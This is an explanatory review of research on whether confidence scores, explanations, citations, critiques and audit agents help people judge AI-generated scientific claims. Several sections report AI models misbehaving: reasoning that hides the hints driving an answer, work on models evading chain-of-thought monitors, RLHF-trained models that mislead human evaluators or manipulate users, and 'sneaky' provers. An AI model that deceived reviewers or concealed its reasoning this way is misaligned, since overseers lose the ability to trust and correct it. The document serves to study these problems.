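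Another approach is to run the system several times and count how often it reaches the same answer. If nine runs in ten agree, the estimate is 90%. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for a similar method that groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they vary. Agreement shows that the system is consistent, but it may be repeating the same error. The agent that answered PECAM1 after Zhang and Li had deleted the gene might well give that answer every time, because its prior knowledge would be the same in every run. Repetition also takes a lot of computing time when one run lasts 12 hours.

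Using several different models helps less than it might seem. Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation was 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 after a provisional regrading, so the size of the overlap is uncertain.

Developers can also train a separate predictor on past claims whose truth is known. Some predictors, called probes, look for signs of error in the model's internal activity, but according to Yona and colleagues, they generalise poorly to new kinds of questions. A predictor's estimates can also be too high when true claims are rarer than in its training data. In the test set for *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, exactly half of the hypotheses in every field of biology are true, and the paper acknowledges that this may explain why calibration carried over from one field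 to another. If a predictor trained on data with that balance correctly gives a hypothesis a 90% chance of being true, the same evidence would justify only 50% in a field where one hypothesis in ten is true.

### Sets and intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, or a range of values, in place of a single probability. To get 90% coverage, a developer could proceed as follows:

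1. Collect 99 past cases with known answers, and score how badly the true answer fitted the model's prediction in each.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, include every possible answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The true answer will then be in the set at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce larger sets. If the set for GX7 is "shortens survival, lengthens survival or has no effect", it is certain to contain the truth, but it doesn't help a reviewer because it rules nothing out.

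The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the past ones, and only on average. Suppose 80% of past cases concern well-studied genes and 20% concern obscure ones, and the sets contain the truth 95% of the time for the first group and 70% for the second. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If the next project deals only with obscure genes, coverage drops to 70%, and reviewers can't tell from the output. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) shows that the standard method loses coverage in this way on artificial data, and offers versions that maintain it if the developer can estimate which group a new case belongs to. That may be hard for a new scientific conclusion, which is often interesting because few past cases resemble it.

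An ordinary confidence interval has an even narrower meaning. The interval for GX7 accounts for the role of chance in which patients entered the study, but not for the search through 166 genes.

### What people infer from an AI's wording

Models often contain some information about their own reliability that readers never see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information is lost. They recruited 301 adults in the United States, most without special knowledge of the topics, and gave each person 40 questions with a model's answers. Participants saw the model's explanation for each answer, but not its token probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

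In the first experiment, with ordinary explanations, the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and whether it began with words such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Hedged wording lowered people's estimates, and longer explanations raised them without making people any better at spotting errors.

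The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's token probability, to simulate a model that hedges when it should. On those responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better than in the first experiment. But when participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they were no more accurate. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

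The failure to improve accuracy may matter less for a scientific reviewer. The participants could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A reviewer can send a doubtful claim for further tests without knowing the right answer, so better separation would be useful in itself. However, the study used short questions with known answers, and its models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are long out of date.

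The gains also came from hedges that matched the model's uncertainty. Hedging that is unrelated to whether an answer is wrong may only make people warier. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedged language lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers without improving accuracy.

### Showing people a number

Displaying a confidence score has mixed effects. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions together with AI systems, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched their answer.

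People aren't always more likely to accept an AI's judgment when it is more confident. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a test in which people saw an AI's verdict on whether a statement was truthful, given at one of five levels of confidence. They wrongly rejected confident verdicts that someone was lying.

Explaining why an AI is uncertain may not add much. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were about 0.2 points less confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was low. The drop was nearly the same whether or not they saw an explanation of the uncertainty. The explanations also did not change how much participants said they relied on the AI.

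An overall accuracy figure has a similar problem. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% once they saw its answers, still well below 76%, so they probably rejected much good advice.

When people rely on an AI too little, overstating its confidence can improve their accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it was. The dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested might also have benefited from inflated confidence, since they would have scored higher by copying the AI every time. But inflated confidence makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong, so it would do harm where accepting a wrong answer has serious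 consequences.

People can learn to correct for a misleading score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 online participants judge 50 times whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was most common. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each judgement, participants learned whether they were right.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
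|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the end, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the AI.

Two features of the experiment make this result optimistic for scientific review. The scores separated right from wrong almost perfectly (the parameters in Li and Steyvers imply an AUROC above 0.99), far better than anything reported for real models. Participants also got immediate feedback, whereas a scientist who accepts a proposed mechanism may wait years to learn whether it was right, and may never learn whether the ones they rejected were.

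A displayed number may also influence reviewers who mean to judge for themselves. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026) describe it as one of the most robust findings about human decisions. Reviewers can at least see this influence if they write down their own estimate before looking at the AI's.

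None of these experiments gave people conformal prediction sets. The closest evidence is earlier work cited in *AI, Take the Wheel*, in which people made better decisions with an estimate and an interval than with the estimate alone.

### Evidence from experts

Most of the evidence on experts comes from medicine. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or the communication of uncertainty. In 38 of those 53, aids such as heatmaps, similar past cases or confidence scores improved the accuracy of diagnosis or made the AI's output easier to interpret. In 22, including some of the same studies, some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much.

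These counts don't isolate the effect of a confidence score, because the review groups scores with heatmaps and other explanations. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a more direct comparison, in which medical diagnoses were more accurate when the AI's advice included confidence information. But a doctor reading scans sees many similar cases with a fixed list of possible diagnoses, and AI developers can measure confidence on thousands of earlier scans. A reviewer of a new mechanism or theorem has no fixed list of possible answers and no large set of similar cases on which the AI's confidence has been measured.

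None of the experiments described here tested whether scientists judge AI-generated scientific conclusions better with a confidence estimate than without one. The evidence for giving reviewers an estimate comes from lay people answering short questions and doctors making diagnoses. It gives some reason to expect that a score that separates true claims from false ones would help reviewers decide what to check, but little support for using the score instead of checking.

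A track record would probably be more useful than the system's stated confidence alone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study in which people's acceptance of an AI's answers was affected more by the accuracy they had observed than by its stated confidence. A laboratory could record each estimate with the exact claim and the result when the claim is later tested. A reviewer who sees "90% confident" on an association like GX7 could then also see that 35 of the last 50 such claims held up in new patients.

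## Do explanations, reasoning and citations make reviewers more accurate or only more trusting?

Besides a confidence estimate, an AI system can give reasons for its answer, in the form of highlighted words, a written argument, citations or a transcript of the model's reasoning. Developers hope that people will use these to judge whether the answer is sound, and so accept more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones.

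But reasons may simply persuade, so that people accept more of everything. An experiment can then show higher accuracy even though nobody has become a better judge. If every question has two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, then

change in accuracy = AI accuracy × change in right answers accepted − (1 − AI accuracy) × change in wrong answers accepted

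Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and explanations make reviewers 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. The reviewers' accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, even though they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A fair test therefore has to include wrong answers and report separately how often reviewers accept them.

### The early experiments

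*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this kind with 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants saw a recommended answer and a confidence level from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

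On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, which is no real difference. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 reviews, so a gain of one point on its right answers offsets a loss of about five points on its wrong ones.

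Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those errors unaided. The logic questions were a harder test because Bansal and colleagues had prepared a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, much as a language model does when it justifies a wrong answer.

Explanations also did little to help people screen job applicants. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Each participant judged 16 CVs, half from suitable candidates, and the AI's advice was right for 12. Three experiments tested explanations, either a heatmap over the text of the CV or a chart of how well the candidate met each criterion.

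| Type of explanation | Correct without advice | Correct with AI advice | Correct with explained AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Heatmap, different time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Chart | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%. With or without explanations, participants judged 77% to 78% of CVs correctly when the advice was right but only 61% to 63% when it was wrong, well below people's accuracy without advice. Those who followed wrong advice rated its quality about as highly as those who followed right advice.

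*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So when a study finds that explanations improved accuracy, people may have moved closer to a better AI's answers without learning to catch its errors. Most of these experiments used older systems that classified or predicted, and few resembled the review of a research report.

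### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that these disappointing results occur because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If understanding the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking it.

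In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted as many of the AI's wrong answers with explanations as without. In harder mazes, where working alone took much more effort, they accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations. They accepted even fewer when the explanations were easier to follow or when correct answers earned higher pay.

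A simplified version of the argument is that a check is worthwhile if

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking

About 14.5% of Kosmos's data-analysis claims were wrong. Suppose believing a wrong claim wastes ten hours of laboratory work. Checking a claim would then save up to 0.145 × 10, or about 1.5 hours, on average. Repeating the analysis takes two hours by the estimate Mitchener and colleagues used, so a reviewer who counts only hours would accept the claim unchecked. Checking becomes worthwhile if a link straight to the relevant line of output reduces the time to 20 minutes. This assumes the quick check would catch the error, which is likely for a misread table but not for a badly chosen method.

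*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify that the answer is correct. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer. Highlighted words show what influenced a verdict on a beer review, but the reader still has to read the review to know whether the verdict is right. The hiring charts have the same weakness, because they show how well a candidate meets a criterion but not which part of the CV supports that rating. A route through a maze does help with verification, since anyone can trace it to see whether it reaches the exit. A Lean proof is an extreme case, because the explanation itself is what a program checks.

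Scientific explanations vary in how easy they are to verify. A reviewer can easily check a claim like "The hazard ratio is 1.4, from this row of this file." But a page of sensible biology may accompany "The cooled brains probably recycled nucleotides" without making that claim any easier to verify.

### Citations

A citation should make checking easier because it tells the reader where to look. It also makes a text look well researched, even if nobody checks it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) separated these two effects in an experiment with 4,927 adults representative of the US population. Participants read AI-generated answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some saw answers without references, while others saw answers with references, some of which were valid and some invented or broken.

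References made people trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them. It made no difference whether the references were valid. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the same answers without references, so they were not ignoring the links.

The answer text was the same in every condition, so someone who trusted it despite a broken link wasn't necessarily wrong about its content. Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, not whether people could tell true statements from false ones. Still, a reader who values references as support for the text should trust the text less when the references don't exist.

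References increased trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, which suggests that scientists may be less susceptible. But every literature claim in a Kosmos report has a citation, and five of the 28 claims that the graders checked did not hold up. A reviewer who sees the citations but doesn't open the papers can't tell those five from the other 23.

### More explanation in code review

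Code review is closer to scientific review, because a reviewer reads technical work and decides whether to accept it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people nine real changes to Python programs, each with a GPT-4o recommendation to accept or reject it. About half were professional developers, and the rest were students or had other jobs. Each participant saw three changes at each of three levels of explanation.

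| What participants saw | Trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed notes on the code | 3.99 | 77% | 166 seconds |

Trust was highest with the fullest explanation, but agreement was highest with the shorter one. A designer relying on a trust questionnaire would therefore misjudge which version people follow most. The drop in agreement from 89% to 77% could be due to chance, but the rise from 67% to 89% is unlikely to be.

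Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed notes give people more to object to. One participant overruled a recommendation because the AI's argument seemed to contradict it, as a careful reviewer should. But every recommendation matched the project maintainers' decision, so each disagreement counted as a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra scrutiny would have exposed bad advice. A software error also paired some code changes with some levels of explanation more often than others, so some of the differences between explanation levels may come from the code itself.

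Participants gave their highest trust rating to explanations that many of them had probably read only in part. The reasons averaged 320 words and the detailed notes another 473. Reading both at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute takes about 200 seconds, which is longer than participants spent on the whole task, including the code.

### Assistants that argue for wrong answers

Unlike a written explanation, an AI assistant can answer a reader's objections. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people resist an assistant that argues for a false answer. University students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to defend. In the first four discussions, it defended only right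 answers, only wrong answers or, in some experiments, two of each. The fifth showed how much this record affected students' willingness to follow it.

In the first experiment, with 123 students, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. The assistant always disagreed with the student, so it was right about half the time. The conversations raised average confidence from 21% to 76% but didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51% to 47%.

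The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test for the assistant because it argued for the wrong answer to a fifth question that the student had already answered correctly with high confidence. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a message presenting the wrong answer as correct. Some students learned after each question whether they had been right. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

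| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Conversation | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students accepted the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a bare answer. Students who received feedback learned to discount an assistant that had misled them, but those who received none followed an assistant that had made four errors at least as readily as one that had made no errors. Reviewers of new science seldom get such feedback.

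Knowledge gave the students some protection against bad arguments. Jones and colleagues pooled the first conversations from two experiments, which covered questions that students had answered with high confidence. When the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On questions where students had started out unsure, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. Experts can therefore expect to resist bad arguments best on topics they know well, but a new mechanism or theorem is often unfamiliar even to them.

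These results probably overstate the danger of ordinary explanations, because the researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and the students could not look anything up. The third experiment's final question also involved only wrong advice, so it can't show whether conversation would have helped people accept right answers.

### Experts

The dermatologists described earlier saw the AI's verdict on each skin lesion but no reasons for it, so their results are a baseline for how experts treat unexplained advice. They switched to right advice in 10% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 86%. Right advice raised their accuracy by 3 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 7. Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists who trusted the AI more followed both its right and its wrong advice more often. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, but early-career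 and established dermatologists gained similarly little from it.

These doctors relied on the AI too little, so an explanation that only raised their trust would probably have helped them, as inflated confidence would. But for a new kind of scientific conclusion, reviewers usually don't know whether the AI is more reliable than they are.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested AI explanations on 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps.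 Some of the biased model's heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, which could have helped clinicians notice the bias, but the improvement of about two points could easily be chance.

Most of the harm from the wrong advice remained even though the clinicians had relevant expertise and visible clues that the advice was wrong. A heatmap is a poor explanation by Fok and Weld's standard, because it shows which areas influenced the model's diagnosis but not whether the diagnosis is correct. The result therefore doesn't rule out benefits from explanations that an expert can verify.

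Medical research often measures trust by self-report, which can't settle whether explanations make reviewers more accurate or only more trusting. Of the 140 studies in Strong and colleagues' review, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied mainly on self-report. People may also misjudge whether their trust is justified. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted their AI system more were also more likely to say that their trust matched its performance. The survey didn't measure that performance independently, so it can't show whether these users were right or only confident.

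### Does the reasoning report what drove the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is faithful if it reports the factors that actually determined the answer. An experimenter can test this much as Zhang and Li tested their agents, by changing the input:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
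3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning mentions that it used the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured how often models that used a hint in the prompt acknowledged it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the model typically gave a different justification for its answer. These unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so reviewers can't treat length as a sign of faithfulness. Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may not apply to current systems.

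A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested how well another AI model could predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. By this measure, most leading models were fairly but not perfectly transparent, and longer reasoning generally made prediction easier. Neither paper tested whether human experts can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning.

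In scientific work, a long derivation probably has to appear in the model's reasoning because the model needs the intermediate steps, but a preference for the expected answer, such as PECAM1 in Zhang and Li's test, need not be stated there.

How much the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning matters depends on the kind of review. A reviewer can check whether a proof is valid by checking its steps, regardless of how the model found it. Faithfulness does matter to a reviewer who wants to know whether the system tried 165 other genes, though the run record would be a better source. Faithful reasoning can also be wrong, since it may accurately describe the model's reliance on a bad assumption.

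### Training for approval

Developers often train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training rewards answers that people approve of, so it may reward persuasive errors as well as correct answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training models with rewards that stood in for human approval made their answers more convincing but not more correct. The models answered questions about long texts and solved programming problems, and people had a few minutes to judge each answer. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. Some wrong answers about the texts cited invented or selective evidence, and some faulty programs passed simple tests and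 were harder to read.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of right answers and at first accepts 40% of wrong ones. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. If the reviewer later accepts 64% of wrong answers, the multiplier falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.64, or 1.4, so the review loses most of its value.

The evidence that training for approval makes errors harder to spot is now in dispute. A critique posted on LessWrong in 2025 attributed much of the original result to bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic. Its corrected version of one experiment found no evidence for the original claim. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers separate support for the effect. Models trained on users' approval learned to manipulate the users who were easiest to influence,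 though those users were simulated. The effect remains plausible, but nobody has established how large it is in models that scientists use.

### Training for checkability

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to produce the opposite effect in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check:

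1. The small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The large model, the prover, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. In a separate "sneaky" role, the prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses, so that the prover can't succeed just by sounding right. As training progressed, people who had taken no part in it and were working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. After OpenAI trained a model for correct answers alone, people made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions as they had before.

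The model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose dividing the work between two models. One finds the answer, and the other rewrites the solution to be easier to check without changing the answer. The rewritten solution would not show readers how the first model found the answer, but it would make it easier for them to judge whether the answer is right.

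The method's use in science is limited because, during training, the rewards for the helpful and sneaky roles depend on knowing which solutions are correct. School mathematics problems have known answers, and a proof assistant can check proofs of harder theorems. But testing a proposed mechanism in biology may take years of experiments, and a model trained to write checkable solutions to settled questions may not write as clearly about open ones.

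## Do critiques and AI auditors help experts find errors?

Explanations and citations mostly support an answer, so they can make a wrong one more persuasive. A critique, by contrast, is a specific, checkable statement of what may be wrong with a claim, such as "the report leaves out 165 other genes that the system tested". An audit agent is an AI system that searches a run record to answer a reviewer's questions and test claims. Either could quickly lead a reviewer to a conclusion's weak points, but a critic that is as likely to object to sound work as to unsound work mostly wastes the reviewer's time.

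### What reviewers catch without help

Medical editors have measured reviewers' unaided performance by planting errors in manuscripts. In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

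Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper. Some then received training, but the averages for the next two papers were only 2.7 and 3.0.

A typical reviewer therefore caught between a quarter and a third of the major errors. If three reviewers each caught 29% independently, together they would catch about 64%. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors.

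These reviewers read medical papers by human authors and had no access to the data or code. The experiments also counted only the planted errors that reviewers caught, not how often they objected to something sound.

### What makes a critique usable

A usable critique identifies the claim, the fault and the evidence, so that the reviewer can check whether the critique is right. A comment such as "the statistics are weak" is too vague to check.

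Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, reproduce an AI-written critique of this kind. The paper under review proposed a faster way to simulate moving molecules, and presented it as reliable enough to run without supervision. At each step the method solves a matrix equation built from molecular shapes it has already seen. If two of those shapes are nearly identical, the equation can become unsolvable. The AI critic objected that the software had no safeguard against this, and gave four pieces of evidence:

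- the sentence in the paper that describes the step;
- the line of code that passes the matrix to a standard solver without checking it;
- a warning in the solver's documentation;
- a test in which the code failed on such a matrix.

An expert could verify all four in minutes without trusting the critic. The expert would also see that the test shows the code can fail, but leaves open whether it failed in any simulation the paper reports.

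Kim and colleagues therefore had scientists judge whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem exists in the paper. If it was correct, the scientists rated how much it mattered. If it mattered at least a little, they decided whether the critic had given enough evidence.

The correctness of objections is especially important with AI critics, because a model instructed to find fault will usually raise an objection. Suppose a critic raises a serious objection to 90% of wrong conclusions but also to 60% of right ones. If 20 of 100 conclusions are wrong, it objects to 18 wrong ones and 48 right ones. A conclusion that draws an objection then has a 27% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% before, so the objection alone is weak evidence of an error. But if the reviewer can check each of the 66 objections in ten minutes, they can identify the 18 wrong conclusions in 11 hours.

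### Early model critics and debates

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. A person working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Human reviewers can therefore help by filtering out a critic's false objections, even when they would have found few of the errors themselves.

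In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. The result may not carry over to disputes about a new mechanism in biology, because there is seldom a text that settles them.

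Debate experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Real AI systems are right more than half the time, so always believing them is a harder baseline to beat.

### Why checking can make people more confident in a wrong answer

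In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two aids under this more realistic condition. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and its initial answers were right 75% of the time. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them also read an AI-written argument for each option before the discussion. The discussions raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the AI's initial answer every time. Participants who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly.

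In a comparison that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on questions the AI had got wrong. The arguments also made people more cautious in general. On average, the discussion multiplied the odds that participants gave to the AI's answer by about 2.9 if they had read both arguments and 5.0 if they had not. The researchers found no clear sign that the arguments reduced this increase more when the AI was wrong, so the arguments may have made people warier of the AI rather than better at recognising its errors.

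The second study gave people much more time, with 106 freelancers each answering 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list included a suggestion to look up the exact meaning of each disputed word.

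| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, web research and suggested questions | 73% |
| Web research only (10 people, not randomly assigned) | 73% |

The suggested questions did not help, perhaps because experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers. The group without AI was so small that this could easily reflect who happened to be in it.

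The most troubling result is that participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their own research. This happened even in a group that earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

A wrong answer can come with many true details, and each one that a reader confirms feels like support. Suppose a detail in the AI's reasoning is true 95% of the time when its final answer is right, and 80% of the time when its final answer is wrong. Then

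confirming a detail multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2

finding a false detail multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25

One false detail outweighs six confirmed ones. A reader who gives false and confirmed details equal weight will usually become more confident in the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Participants' confidence in wrong answers rose as they learned more, though it would have fallen on average if they had weighed the evidence correctly. They may have given confirmations too much weight, or the web may have misled them on the same questions that had misled GPT-4.

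The participants were not experts, and both models are long out of date. Scientists reviewing work in their own field often know things that an AI system does not. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment and concluded that the participants had probably done well by answering what they knew and leaving the rest to the model. Experts could benefit in the same way, but the benefit would shrink as models learn more of what experts know.

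### An auditor that can read the record

The AI assistants in those studies could use only their own knowledge. An audit agent can also look up what happened during a run. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system built to make this possible. The system works in rounds, and a scientist can choose or rewrite the hypothesis before each one. It saves a checkpoint after every query and keeps every version of its code. The audit agent can search these files but can't change them while it assists a reviewer.

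To test the auditor, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying variable stars and falsified 25 of them by changing numbers and sample sizes, exaggerating effects, removing caveats and claiming checks that never took place. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditor, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

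They scored it with F1, which combines two rates:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all falsified claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 of 1 means that the auditor flagged every falsified claim and nothing else. With DiscoveryAgent's record, the auditor scored 0.965, about what it would get by catching 24 of the 25 falsified claims and wrongly flagging one sound claim. With only the report, its score fell to 0.268, about what it would get by catching four of the 25 and flagging no sound claims.

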